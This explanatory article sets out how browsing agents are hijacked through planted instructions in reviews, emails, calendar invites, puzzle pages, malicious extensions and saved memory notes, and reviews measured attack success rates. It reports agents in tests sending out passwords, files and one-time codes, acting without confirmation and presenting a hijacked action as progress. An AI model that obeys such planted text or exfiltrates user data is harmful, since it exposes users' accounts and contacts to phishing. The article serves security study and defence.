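# How compromised browsing agents collect personal information and how it is reused in phishing

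## What is a browsing agent, and when is it compromised?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task its user has described in ordinary language, such as summarising a page, filling in a form or finding a cheap flight. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each step, and conventional software performs it in a browser. A browser that has such an agent built in or added as an extension is called an agentic browser. Examples include Perplexity's Comet and Google Chrome with the Gemini agent. Companies now sell these agents to ordinary customers. Anthropic includes its extension, Claude in Chrome, in every paid Claude plan. ChatGPT's Work mode can fill in forms, send messages and download files in a user's open Chrome tabs, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome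 tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026).

A browsing agent is compromised when it follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Security researchers call this hijacking. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or to the model, because instructions in a comment, review or email that the agent reads can be enough.

### The loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as "a loop." At each step, the software around the model, usually called the harness, converts the current page into a form the model can process and sends it with the user's task. The model returns one or more actions: go to an address, click a button, type some text, or finish. The harness performs them, and the cycle repeats with the updated page. Developers who build their own agent with OpenAI's *Computer use* guide write this loop themselves. Their program runs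 the model's actions in order, sends back a capture of the updated screen, and repeats until the model returns no more actions.

The user typically gives the task once, at the start, so over twenty steps the model may receive one instruction from its user and twenty pages written mostly by other people.

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts browsing agents, which use language models, with older tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer, which follow a fixed script. A script that clicks "Continue" will click it regardless of the surrounding text. An agent decides what to do by reading the page, so it can handle a site nobody prepared it for, but the text on that site can also change what it does next.

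### How the agent reads a page

The page reaches the model as text, an image, or both. The text comes from the page's code, which the browser holds as a tree of headings, links, boxes and buttons called the document object model (DOM). Many harnesses use a shorter version, the accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. The harness numbers each element, and the model gives the number of the one to click. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. *TimeWarp* (2026), an evaluation of web agents, shows a wiki's home page as page code, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The accessibility tree reduces the dense page code to short numbered lines, each giving an element's type and label.

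Many agents combine these methods. *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the security company Zenity Labs, reports that the model in Anthropic's extension can call separate tools for a page's accessibility tree, its raw text and a screenshot. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* warns that opening the extension's side panel triggers screenshots of the active tab, so the model receives whatever is on the screen.

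The form in which an agent receives a page affects which attacks can work. An agent that reads only page code may miss words inside a picture, while an agent that works from screenshots will read them. Shapira and colleagues point out that a hybrid agent, which uses both code and screenshots, can be attacked through either, and that plain text on the page reaches every type.

None of these forms shows who wrote each part of a page. A modern web page combines the site's own text with advertisements, customer reviews and widgets from other companies. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a measurement that found third parties on 92% of pages. Once the harness has flattened such a page, an outsider's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. The browser's own records would only partly restore the missing information. Iqbal traced who had created or changed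 each element on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. This happens because the browser treats anything an outside script writes into a page as belonging to that page.

### Where the browser runs

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends heavily on which accounts it can use. Shapira and colleagues sort agents into three types on this basis.

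An extension works inside the user's own browser, with its open tabs and authenticated sessions. An authenticated session is the state of being logged in to a site, which lets the browser act as the user there. Claude in Chrome works this way, "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an equivalent for ChatGPT, which works in a person's regular Chrome on sites where they are already signed in. Browsers with a built-in agent, such as Comet, are similar to extensions for most purposes, since the agent works in the browser a person uses every day. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) write in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in some of these products the agent "becomes" the user.

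The second type opens a fresh browser on the user's own machine. It starts without the user's saved passwords or cookies (the small files that keep a person logged in). Shapira and colleagues note that it can still reach files on the computer. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app resembles this type. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that it keeps its own browser state and does not use the user's Chrome profile.

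The third type, a remote isolated browser, runs on the provider's computers. It has no access to the user's files or existing logins, but it may build up logins of its own. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a login made there persists for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A task can continue unwatched after the user closes the laptop, although it pauses for sign-ins and for confirmation of consequential actions.

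These categories already overlap. Anthropic's desktop app has a separate built-in browser that by default starts without the user's logins. When first opened, however, it offers to import cookies from the user's main browser, and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says that every site in the list is selected by default. Once the built-in browser has imported a webmail login, it is about as useful to an attacker as an extension. The type of agent is therefore less informative than the list of sites it is logged in to when it encounters the hostile text. Product names are also a poor guide. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated their full attack on Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser, which OpenAI then scheduled for shutdown on 9 August 2026. Its agent functions moved into ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based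 agentic work*.

### Why text on a page can act as a command

A person reading a hotel review that said "now open your email" would see at once that the reviewer had no authority to give orders, but a language model has no separate channel for orders. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens (small chunks of text) containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers insert tags to mark the source of each part and train models to give some roles more weight than others. The same paper reports that models still confuse the roles, and that this confusion predicts when injections succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges such tags and warnings to be good engineering practice but not a hard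 security boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that better training cannot completely close the gap. Perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space, if nothing outside the model enforces a separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, so a model that falls for only one attack in a million would still be consistent with it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar view without the mathematics. It describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

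Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could use this weakness to attack a stranger's system without direct access to it, by putting malicious text where a model was likely to retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the chatbot's own user typed the malicious text to get round its rules. One of their targets was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page on display. Instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the reader. They also anticipated assistants that would read a hostile email, look up personal data and send it out, well before such assistants were common.

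Writers on agents have mostly dropped the word "indirect" and now usually use "prompt injection" to mean instructions placed in content an agent reads, such as a page or an email, which the agent treats as commands. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker. When the injection works, the result is agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines hijacking in similar terms, as malicious instructions in the data an agent takes in, leading it to unintended, harmful actions.

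The underlying fault is an old one in computer security, known as the confused deputy. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a billing file and let users choose the name of its output file. A user without permission to change the billing file could overwrite it by entering its name, because the compiler wrote the output with its own permission. Similarly, a browsing agent uses the permissions of the user's session to act on a target supplied by the page. Because the agent can read on one site and act on another, it connects sites that the browser's same-origin policy keeps apart.

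A compromised agent may appear to work normally. In one of Hossen's test scenarios, the user wanted only a summary of a work page. A planted note led the agent to approve an outsider's access to the user's account. The agent then delivered the summary and listed the approval as progress.

### What the attacker wants

Personal information, often called PII (personally identifiable information) in the technical literature, is anything that identifies a person directly or indirectly. A passport number identifies someone directly, while a job title combined with an employer and a travel date may do so indirectly.

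Phishing messages pose as legitimate to make the recipient click, pay or reveal something. For example, an email sent to thousands of people might imitate a bank and ask for their passwords. Spear phishing is tailored to one person. CAISI's tests included an example in which a hijacked agent had to email everyone the user was due to meet, personalising each message and adding a link that supposedly led to meeting notes.

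Suppose a fictional user, Hanne, is planning a work trip to Lisbon and asks the agent in her browser to compare three hotel bookings she can still cancel. She is logged in to her webmail in another tab. One of the hotel pages carries guest reviews, and a stranger has planted instructions in one of them. The agent reads that review with the rest of the page and treats the instructions as part of its task. It opens her webmail and finds the booking confirmations, which contain her full name, phone number, travel dates and the names of two colleagues. It sends these to the attacker, perhaps by typing them into a form on a page the attacker controls, and then finishes the comparison, which Hanne finds useful. A week later she gets an email that seems to come from the hotel. It has the right dates and colleagues' names, and it asks her to confirm her card. The colleagues may get one too, possibly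 from Hanne's own address. The attack can fail at any step. The model may disregard the planted instructions, the product may require Hanne's approval before the agent opens her webmail or may block the form, and Hanne may call the hotel.

The middle of the story resembles a disclosed attack on a commercial agentic browser that Hossen cites. The user asked only for a summary of a public page, but a comment on that page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's logged-in mailbox and post it back.

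### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Writing about AI agents and fraud often runs together three situations that differ in who controls the agent.

Hanne's is the first: an attacker hijacks an agent that belongs to someone else, and gains the use of that person's logins.

In the second case, a fraudulent site deceives the agent, much as it might deceive a person, but nobody takes the agent over. If Hanne's agent had booked a room on a fake hotel site and typed in her card number, it would still have been carrying out her request, though badly. Iqbal describes a real test of this kind, in which researchers gave Comet the job of ordering an Apple Watch on a site that imitated Walmart's. Comet sometimes entered the stored address and card details and paid without checking with the user first. Roesner and Kohlbrenner likewise list the social engineering of agents separately from prompt injection.

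In the third case, the attacker runs the agent. It might search Hanne's public profiles and her employer's website, then draft a message to her. The attacker doesn't need to inject instructions, because the attacker is the agent's user. Studies in which a test user gives an agent a harmful order closely resemble this case, and Shapira and colleagues distinguish their work from those studies for that reason.

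The first two can be hard to tell apart. In another of Hossen's scenarios, the user tells the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide lists as pending, and a planted entry tells it to send the account's billing events to an outside address. The user did ask for setup work, but Hossen compares the completed action with what the task named, and counts it as unauthorised because the user never chose that address. This rule seems workable. It puts the fake Walmart store in the other of the two categories, because the user did ask for that purchase.

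Evidence from the second and third cases applies only partly to the first. The fake shop shows that an agent may hand over stored personal details when a page requests them as an ordinary part of a task. It does not show that the agent would abandon its task to follow an attacker's instructions, and a defence that scans pages for planted instructions might find none there. Experiments with attacker-run agents show what a model can do with personal details, such as how convincing a message it can write. But that attacker picks the model, states the goal openly and can switch to another model after a refusal. Someone who hijacks Hanne's agent has to work with its existing model and safeguards, and also has to divert it from her request. However, they gain access to her inbox, which their own agent could not open. A success rate from the third case could therefore overstate or understate the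 danger to Hanne.

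## How can an attacker take over someone else's agent?

In most documented takeovers, the attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them. Shapira and colleagues describe an attacker who can post a comment, buy an advertisement or send an email, but who can't run code in the victim's browser, change the user's request or see the model's reasoning. They divide the attack into four stages. During injection, the attacker plants instructions on a page that agents are likely to visit. During perception, the agent collects the page, including the planted text. During interpretation, the model treats that text as part of its task and revises its plan. During execution, the agent carries out the revised plan with whatever access it has.

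In Hanne's case, the stranger only posts the review, and Hanne's own agent does the rest. The stranger can't step in if something goes wrong. A moderator may delete the review, or the agent may never scroll that far, and the stranger may never find out.

### Why helpful text works better than an open command

Developers train models to resist instructions to drop the current task, because these conflict with what the user asked for. Shapira and colleagues instead wrote text that seemed to serve the user's request, a method they call task-aligned injection. Some of it imitated notices saying that a page was out of date and a better version was elsewhere. Following such a notice would seem to help an agent that was asked to summarise the page. Real sites also carry these notices, so a model that ignored all of them would perform worse.

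Loosely worded tasks make an agent easier to take over. When a user asks an agent to "complete" something, the model has to work out the steps itself and can include one that an attacker planted. OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, usually asked for confirmation before posting anything. In one test, the user requested a summary, mentioned going for coffee and told Operator to handle the job end to end. Operator then posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account without asking. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator do this when the user delegated less broadly. They also found that Operator gave fewer warnings when the planted text was worded as a recommendation than when it was worded as an order.

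They give no success rate for undisguised commands, so their study can't show how much the disguise helps. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) make that comparison for AI assistants that manage email. Attacks built from existing templates, which openly told the assistant to obey, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Emails that presented the attacker's goal as mailbox maintenance succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%).

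Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of how the assistant decides. They represent its situation at each step as C = ⟨P, I, M, Ω⟩, where P is the developer's prompt, I is the user's instruction, M is the mailbox content retrieved so far, and Ω is the set of available tools, such as searching, sending and deleting. From C, the language model infers E, the state the mailbox appears to be in, and then picks an operation or declines to act. The attacker controls only part of M. An open command placed there has to outweigh both P and I. The disguised emails instead change E by imitating signs of a technical fault. The operation the attacker wants then looks like the repair, so the assistant can perform it without apparent conflict with its instructions.

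Part of the gap in success rates may be due to better tailoring rather than the disguise. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the disguised emails using knowledge of email systems, whereas the older attacks reused templates.

### What the 80% to 100% figure covers

For their tests, Shapira and colleagues built a travel site called City-Explorer, where visitors could log in and post comments and pictures. They planted instructions there, as any visitor could, then gave four agents legitimate tasks such as summarising the page. The agents were Do Browser, which is a browser extension; Browser Use, which opens a fresh browser on the user's machine; and OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator, which both run remotely. Of these two, only Operator could keep logins between sessions.

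The study lists nine harmful outcomes. An attacker might make the agent switch on the camera or microphone, extract personal information, steal passwords, send out local files, stop early, loop endlessly, act in the user's name, visit a site of the attacker's choosing, or give the user a false answer. In one test, Do Browser joined a video meeting with the camera on, reasoning that this would give it a better summary. In another, it uncovered a Facebook password that the browser had filled in and sent it to the researchers' server. When asked to summarise City-Explorer, Operator described New York City instead.

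The success rates, however, come from Browser Use alone. Shapira and colleagues ran it with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and made 20 attempts for each pairing of model and outcome. Attacks meant to disable or redirect the agent worked 90% to 100% of the time, and those meant to steal files or post on social media worked 80% to 100% of the time. With only 20 attempts, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The researchers also reworded some of the harder attacks slightly for each model, as a patient attacker could. They call the redirection outcome "phishing", but in the documented test the agent only ended up on the BBC's news site, and nobody received a deceptive message.

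The outcome that matters most for Hanne is the extraction of personal information, which the study defines to include private messages, emails, financial statements and activity logs. Extraction requires an authenticated session, stored credentials or valid cookies, so exposure depends on the logins an agent holds. An agent that starts with a clean browser can still expose the accounts it logs in to during the task. OpenOperator, which keeps no logins, is not among the agents listed for this outcome.

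Shapira and colleagues do not demonstrate an agent searching a logged-in mailbox and handing over what it finds. Such an attack is plausible, because the thefts of the Facebook password and the files also involved finding private data and sending it out. But they give no success rate for it, and the 80% to 100% figure does not measure how often it would happen.

The researchers reported their results to all four developers. Browser Use acknowledged the need for more safeguards, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges.

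### Comments, reviews and advertisements

An attacker can plant instructions in a comment or review with only an account on a site that accepts them. Any agent that reads the post may follow the instructions. The post can send the agent to a page the attacker owns, so it need not contain the whole attack.

This kind of attack has worked on commercial products. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet through instructions hidden in a Reddit post. Comet extracted an email address and a one-time passcode, according to The Hacker News. This appears to be the incident Hossen cites. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) extends the finding to images. Brave reported to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 that Comet could take instructions from text in a screenshot that a person would not notice, and published the details on 21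 October. Looking over a page before handing it to an agent is therefore a weak precaution. Brave also told the makers of Fellou, another agentic browser, that a page could inject instructions when the agent navigated to it.

Advertisements cost money and need an advertising network that will carry them, but they let an attacker choose the victims. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an attacker could aim an advertisement at customers of a particular bank in order to steal from their accounts. Advertisements can also appear on sites where outsiders can't comment.

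The evidence for attacks through advertisements is thinner. Shapira and colleagues include advertisements among the attacker's options, but their tests used comments and pictures on their own site. They did not buy advertising space or try to get hostile text past an advertising network's review. Once an advertisement reaches the page, there is little reason to expect an agent to treat it differently from a comment, particularly since Iqbal found that browsers often attribute outsiders' content to the site itself.

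### Email

An attacker who uses email needs only the victim's address, and the agent reads the message while it is already in the victim's private account. An attacker who uses a comment on a hotel page must also get Hanne's agent to leave the hotel site and open her webmail, where her correspondence is.

Wu and colleagues examined this route on a larger scale than the comment studies. They ran 480 controlled trials on four frameworks, the software toolkits developers use to build email assistants. They then tested 63 finished applications across six language models and ten email services, in 870 test instances. Because they could not look inside the finished products, they judged success by observable results in the mailbox and other channels. At least one attack hijacked each of the 63 applications, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average. Not every email worked, and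 about a quarter of the controlled trials failed, but an attacker who can send another email can try again.

Depending on its permissions, the hijacked assistant could search for private information and send it out, send phishing emails, give its owner false answers or disrupt the mailbox. Wu and colleagues informed 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four frameworks. The disclosures have so far produced 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Neither an acknowledgement nor a CVE entry means that the vendor has fixed the problem. The researchers' own prototype blocked the attack by checking the mailbox's real state before acting, a step they found missing from existing applications.

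These assistants mostly reach a mailbox through dedicated search and send tools, whereas a browsing agent clicks through webmail. An attacker could use the same message against both, but the success rates may not apply to browsing agents, because they have to perform more steps and may face different confirmation prompts.

Zenity Labs demonstrated this route at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 by taking over Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. According to Notebookcheck, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim did not have to click anything. As with email, a stranger can often send someone a calendar invitation knowing only their address. Zenity had first shown the attack on Comet in March. *PleaseFix* (Callahan, 2026) reports that some vendors declined to patch their products.

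### Pages that turn the task into a game

Sometimes the attacker controls the whole page and relies largely on the user's own request to get the agent to follow the page's instructions. LayerX, a browser-security company, built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 5 for the sum of 2 and 2. The researchers asked six tools to solve it: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and the Claude extension for Chrome. Each tool worked out that the game rewarded wrong answers and kept playing. In the last step, the page sent the tool to a code repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in, and instructed it to copy the contents of a file. All six copied the login credentials from the file, a harmless one that LayerX had prepared, and passed them to the mock attacker.

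LayerX calls the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero obeys commands because he has accepted a false reality. According to LayerX, an agent that believes it is inside a game stops applying its real-world safety rules. That may be right, but the published test doesn't isolate the cause. The user had asked the agent to win, and the page required it to copy the file in order to win. An agent might also have copied the file if a page had presented this as an ordinary step in a form. LayerX doesn't report testing that. It also doesn't say how many trials it ran, so "six out of six" means that the attack worked at least once on each tool.

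BioShocking is also near the border between hijacking and simple deception, because the user asked the agent to solve a puzzle. Hossen's rule compares what the agent did with what the task specified. Under this rule, BioShocking counts as hijacking, since a request to solve a puzzle does not authorise the agent to give away a password.

The attacker needs their own web page and a way to bring an agent there with a request to play. This is harder than waiting for an agent to summarise a popular article. The attack is most dangerous for agents that work inside the user's logged-in browser, because the final step can lead to any account that is open.

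LayerX reported the problem to most of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported the results that June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Anthropic tried to patch it, but LayerX says the patch failed.

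### Malicious browser extensions

An attacker with an extension in the victim's browser can give the agent orders through the channel its vendor uses, without having to persuade the model that a stranger's text belongs to the task. Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security demonstrated this in September 2026 under the name BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the design that makes it possible. Each assistant has a part inside the browser that can see the screen and take actions, and a model on the vendor's servers that directs it. The part in the browser accepts orders only from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. BragJack's extension altered that page as it loaded and issued its own orders from there.

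*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) gives Weizman's term for this, "prompt forcing", and describes a demonstration in which the agent summarised a user's emails and sent them out. Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages would do little to stop this attack, because the instructions seem to come from the vendor.

The attacker must first get the extension installed and running. It needs two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic. The results differed by product:

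| Product | Could direct the agent | Could read local files | Other access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Browsing history, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 bounty, no CVE entry |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | Fixed on 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 bounty, no CVE entry |
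| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 bounty, no CVE entry |

In the Chrome attack, the oldest of the five, the extension used the Gemini panel's powers without directing the agent, so it was not quite a hijacking. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the flaw to Google and helped fix it. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are based on Forever Security's own account, and The Hacker News describes all five as demonstrations, not attacks seen in use.

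A malicious extension can be dangerous without an agent. If Hanne has given one permission to read and change every site, it can read her webmail itself. Hijacking an agent helps an attacker most when the extension's own permissions are narrow or the agent can reach beyond the browser. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims* covers an example of the first case. According to AI Central, an extension that had declared no permissions could make Claude summarise private Gmail messages, share a file from Google Drive with an outsider and delete the traces. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May 2026 that added permission prompts, but LayerX's researchers got round it within three hours by switching Claude into a mode that acts without asking.

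*ThisBash Escape*, published by Weizman in November 2026, describes a flaw that let attackers use the agent to reach beyond the browser. An extension able to control Claude's website could use a feature called Dispatch to run code through Claude's desktop app, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. A malicious extension on someone's home computer could therefore run code on their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the same design.

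### After the page is closed

A malicious extension runs again whenever the browser starts, so closing a page does not remove it. Text planted in a page can also affect the agent after the page is closed. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it resends the earlier conversation with each new request. If that conversation includes the hostile page, the model reads the attacker's text again when Hanne asks her next question, even if the question has nothing to do with hotels. Starting a new conversation normally clears that text.

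A takeover can last beyond one conversation because some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A hijacked agent might save a false note, for instance that Hanne likes copies of her travel bookings to go to a particular address. In her next conversation, the model would receive that note from the assistant's own records, with no sign that it came from a stranger's review. A filter that checks only web pages would miss it. Deleting the original chat may not remove the note if the product stores notes separately.

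Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in 2023 with a test application that let GPT-4 store notes. A compromised model saved the attacker's instructions in its notes. When the user later opened a new session and asked about the previous conversation, the model read the notes and came under the attacker's control again. The application was small and built for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often a commercial agent would save such a note. LayerX mentions memory poisoning as another way to draw an agent into a false reality, but its BioShocking demonstration relied on the puzzle page.

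A takeover can also recur without a memory feature if the hostile text stays somewhere the agent reads repeatedly. An email containing injected instructions stays in Hanne's mailbox until someone deletes it, and her agent may retrieve it each time she asks about her trip.

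## How often do takeovers succeed against current agents?

In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, planted instructions almost never worked against its browsing agents when the company's strongest safeguards were on. With the safeguards off, roughly 0.3% to 6% of attempts succeeded against the same models, and several other companies' models did worse than Anthropic's on a related test. These rates are far below the 80% to 100% that Shapira and colleagues measured with older models such as GPT-4o. A low rate still doesn't make it safe to leave an agent unsupervised with a mailbox, because the result depends heavily on who is attacking, how often they can try and which safeguards are running.

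The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Some tests reuse a fixed set of known attacks, while others use adaptive attacks, which testers revise based on how a particular model or defence behaves.

### An early government test

In January 2025, CAISI published test results for an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the results show how much a success rate can depend on the attacker.

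CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent uses simulated tools, such as one for sending email, rather than clicking through web pages. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

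CAISI's staff added several attacker tasks with more serious consequences. In one, the attacker tried to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. In others, the aim was to make it send out the user's data in bulk, such as all of their cloud files, to a stranger. In the phishing task described earlier, the aim was to make it send links to fake meeting notes to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI reports that the agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions in all three areas.

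The strongest attack already available in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute on a red-teaming exercise, attacking the model to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks against this model on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The model had not changed, so the 11% mostly measured its resistance to known attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the setting an agent works in.

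CAISI also compared five attacker tasks, including the phishing task, and found an average success rate of 57%. This is not the phishing task's own rate, because the rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script succeeded often, while a long task that involved stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom succeeded much less often. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

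### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose an agent has a probability p of being hijacked each time it meets hostile text, and the encounters are independent. The probability of at least one takeover in n encounters is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of being taken over each time it encounters an attack, the chance of at least one takeover in 100 independent encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 encounters and 63% over 1,000.

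Anthropic tested an earlier version of its Chrome extension against a "Best-of-N" attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the attacker succeeded at a rate of 1% and describes this as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. Because the attacker combined many techniques, the 1% doesn't measure how often a single ordinary hostile page would succeed.

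For an attacker who targets many people, the expected number of takeovers matters more than the risk to any one user. If a hostile email reaches 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number is ten. That holds even if the outcomes are not independent, but the actual number may be far from ten. Many of the agents may run on the same model, so the same text may fail on nearly all of them or work on a large number.

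The formula fits CAISI's own data poorly. If each of 25 independent attempts had a 57% chance of success, the chance that all would fail is 0.43²⁵, or about one in 1.5 billion. Practically every attack should therefore have worked at least once, but the average success rate rose only to 80%.

The likely explanation is that some tasks were much harder than others. For example, if attacks succeed 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on a fifth, the average success rate for one attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacks on the first four tasks have almost certainly succeeded at least once, so the average is 80%. CAISI's tasks need not have split this neatly, but some of the attacks must have been very hard to carry out, with about a 6% chance of success per attempt or less. A 6% chance gives about 80% over 25 attempts, so the average would have been higher if every attack had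 a better chance than that.

If Hanne's agent ignores a planted review on Monday, it will therefore probably ignore the same review on Tuesday. The risk from a hundred encounters with one text is lower than the formula predicts, though the risk from a hundred different texts may be closer to it. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, show the same pattern over more attempts. The agent used a graphical interface with a screen, mouse and keyboard. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, success would have been practically certain long before the 200th, so the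 attack must have failed every time in some scenarios.

### A public contest against 13 models

CAISI's red team was a small group working on one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger exercise, a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan ran it with government AI institutes and several developers of the targeted models. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

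To count as successful, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Hanne's situation is similar, since she receives a useful hotel comparison and has no reason to look further. The published rates therefore leave out many takeovers that a user might have noticed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the overall attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those cases met the remaining criteria.

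That 8.5% was the highest rate in the contest. The lowest was 0.5% of attempts, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

In the eight scenarios closest to web browsing, the agent had to operate web pages from screenshots. The organisers built booking systems, approval forms and moderation dashboards, and placed the hostile text in sidebars, advertisements and other areas an outsider might control. Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that used text-based tools and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the screenshot scenarios was 16.2%, while Opus 4.5's was 1.1%, roughly double its own rate with text-based tools.

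More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, although both models scored around 85% on a difficult science test. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between science scores and resistance to attack, and it could be due to chance. They think the way a developer trains its models matters more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives an example from a separate evaluation, in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were in some cases easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails and giving away login credentials.

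Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because the contest gave attackers unusual advantages. Participants could read the conversation preceding the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while the stranger who plants a review for Hanne's agent has neither piece of information.

The contest rates may still understate what a skilled attacker could do. Participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging, and the published rates count every experiment as an attempt. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, and someone who used a tested attack from one of them might do much better than the average participant. Successes against each model grew fairly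 steadily throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

After the contest, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who posts a hostile comment can't tell which agents will read it, and so has good reason to develop it against the most resistant model available.

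Some attacks needed only small changes to work in new situations. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. LayerX's puzzle page used a similar idea, and these results give some support to LayerX's view that an agent inside a fiction stops applying its usual rules. They don't prove it, because nobody tested the same attacks without the fiction.

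### What developers report for browser use

Developers publish much of their own testing in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 in a test designed for its browser products. Fable 5.1 is one version behind, since Anthropic released its successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

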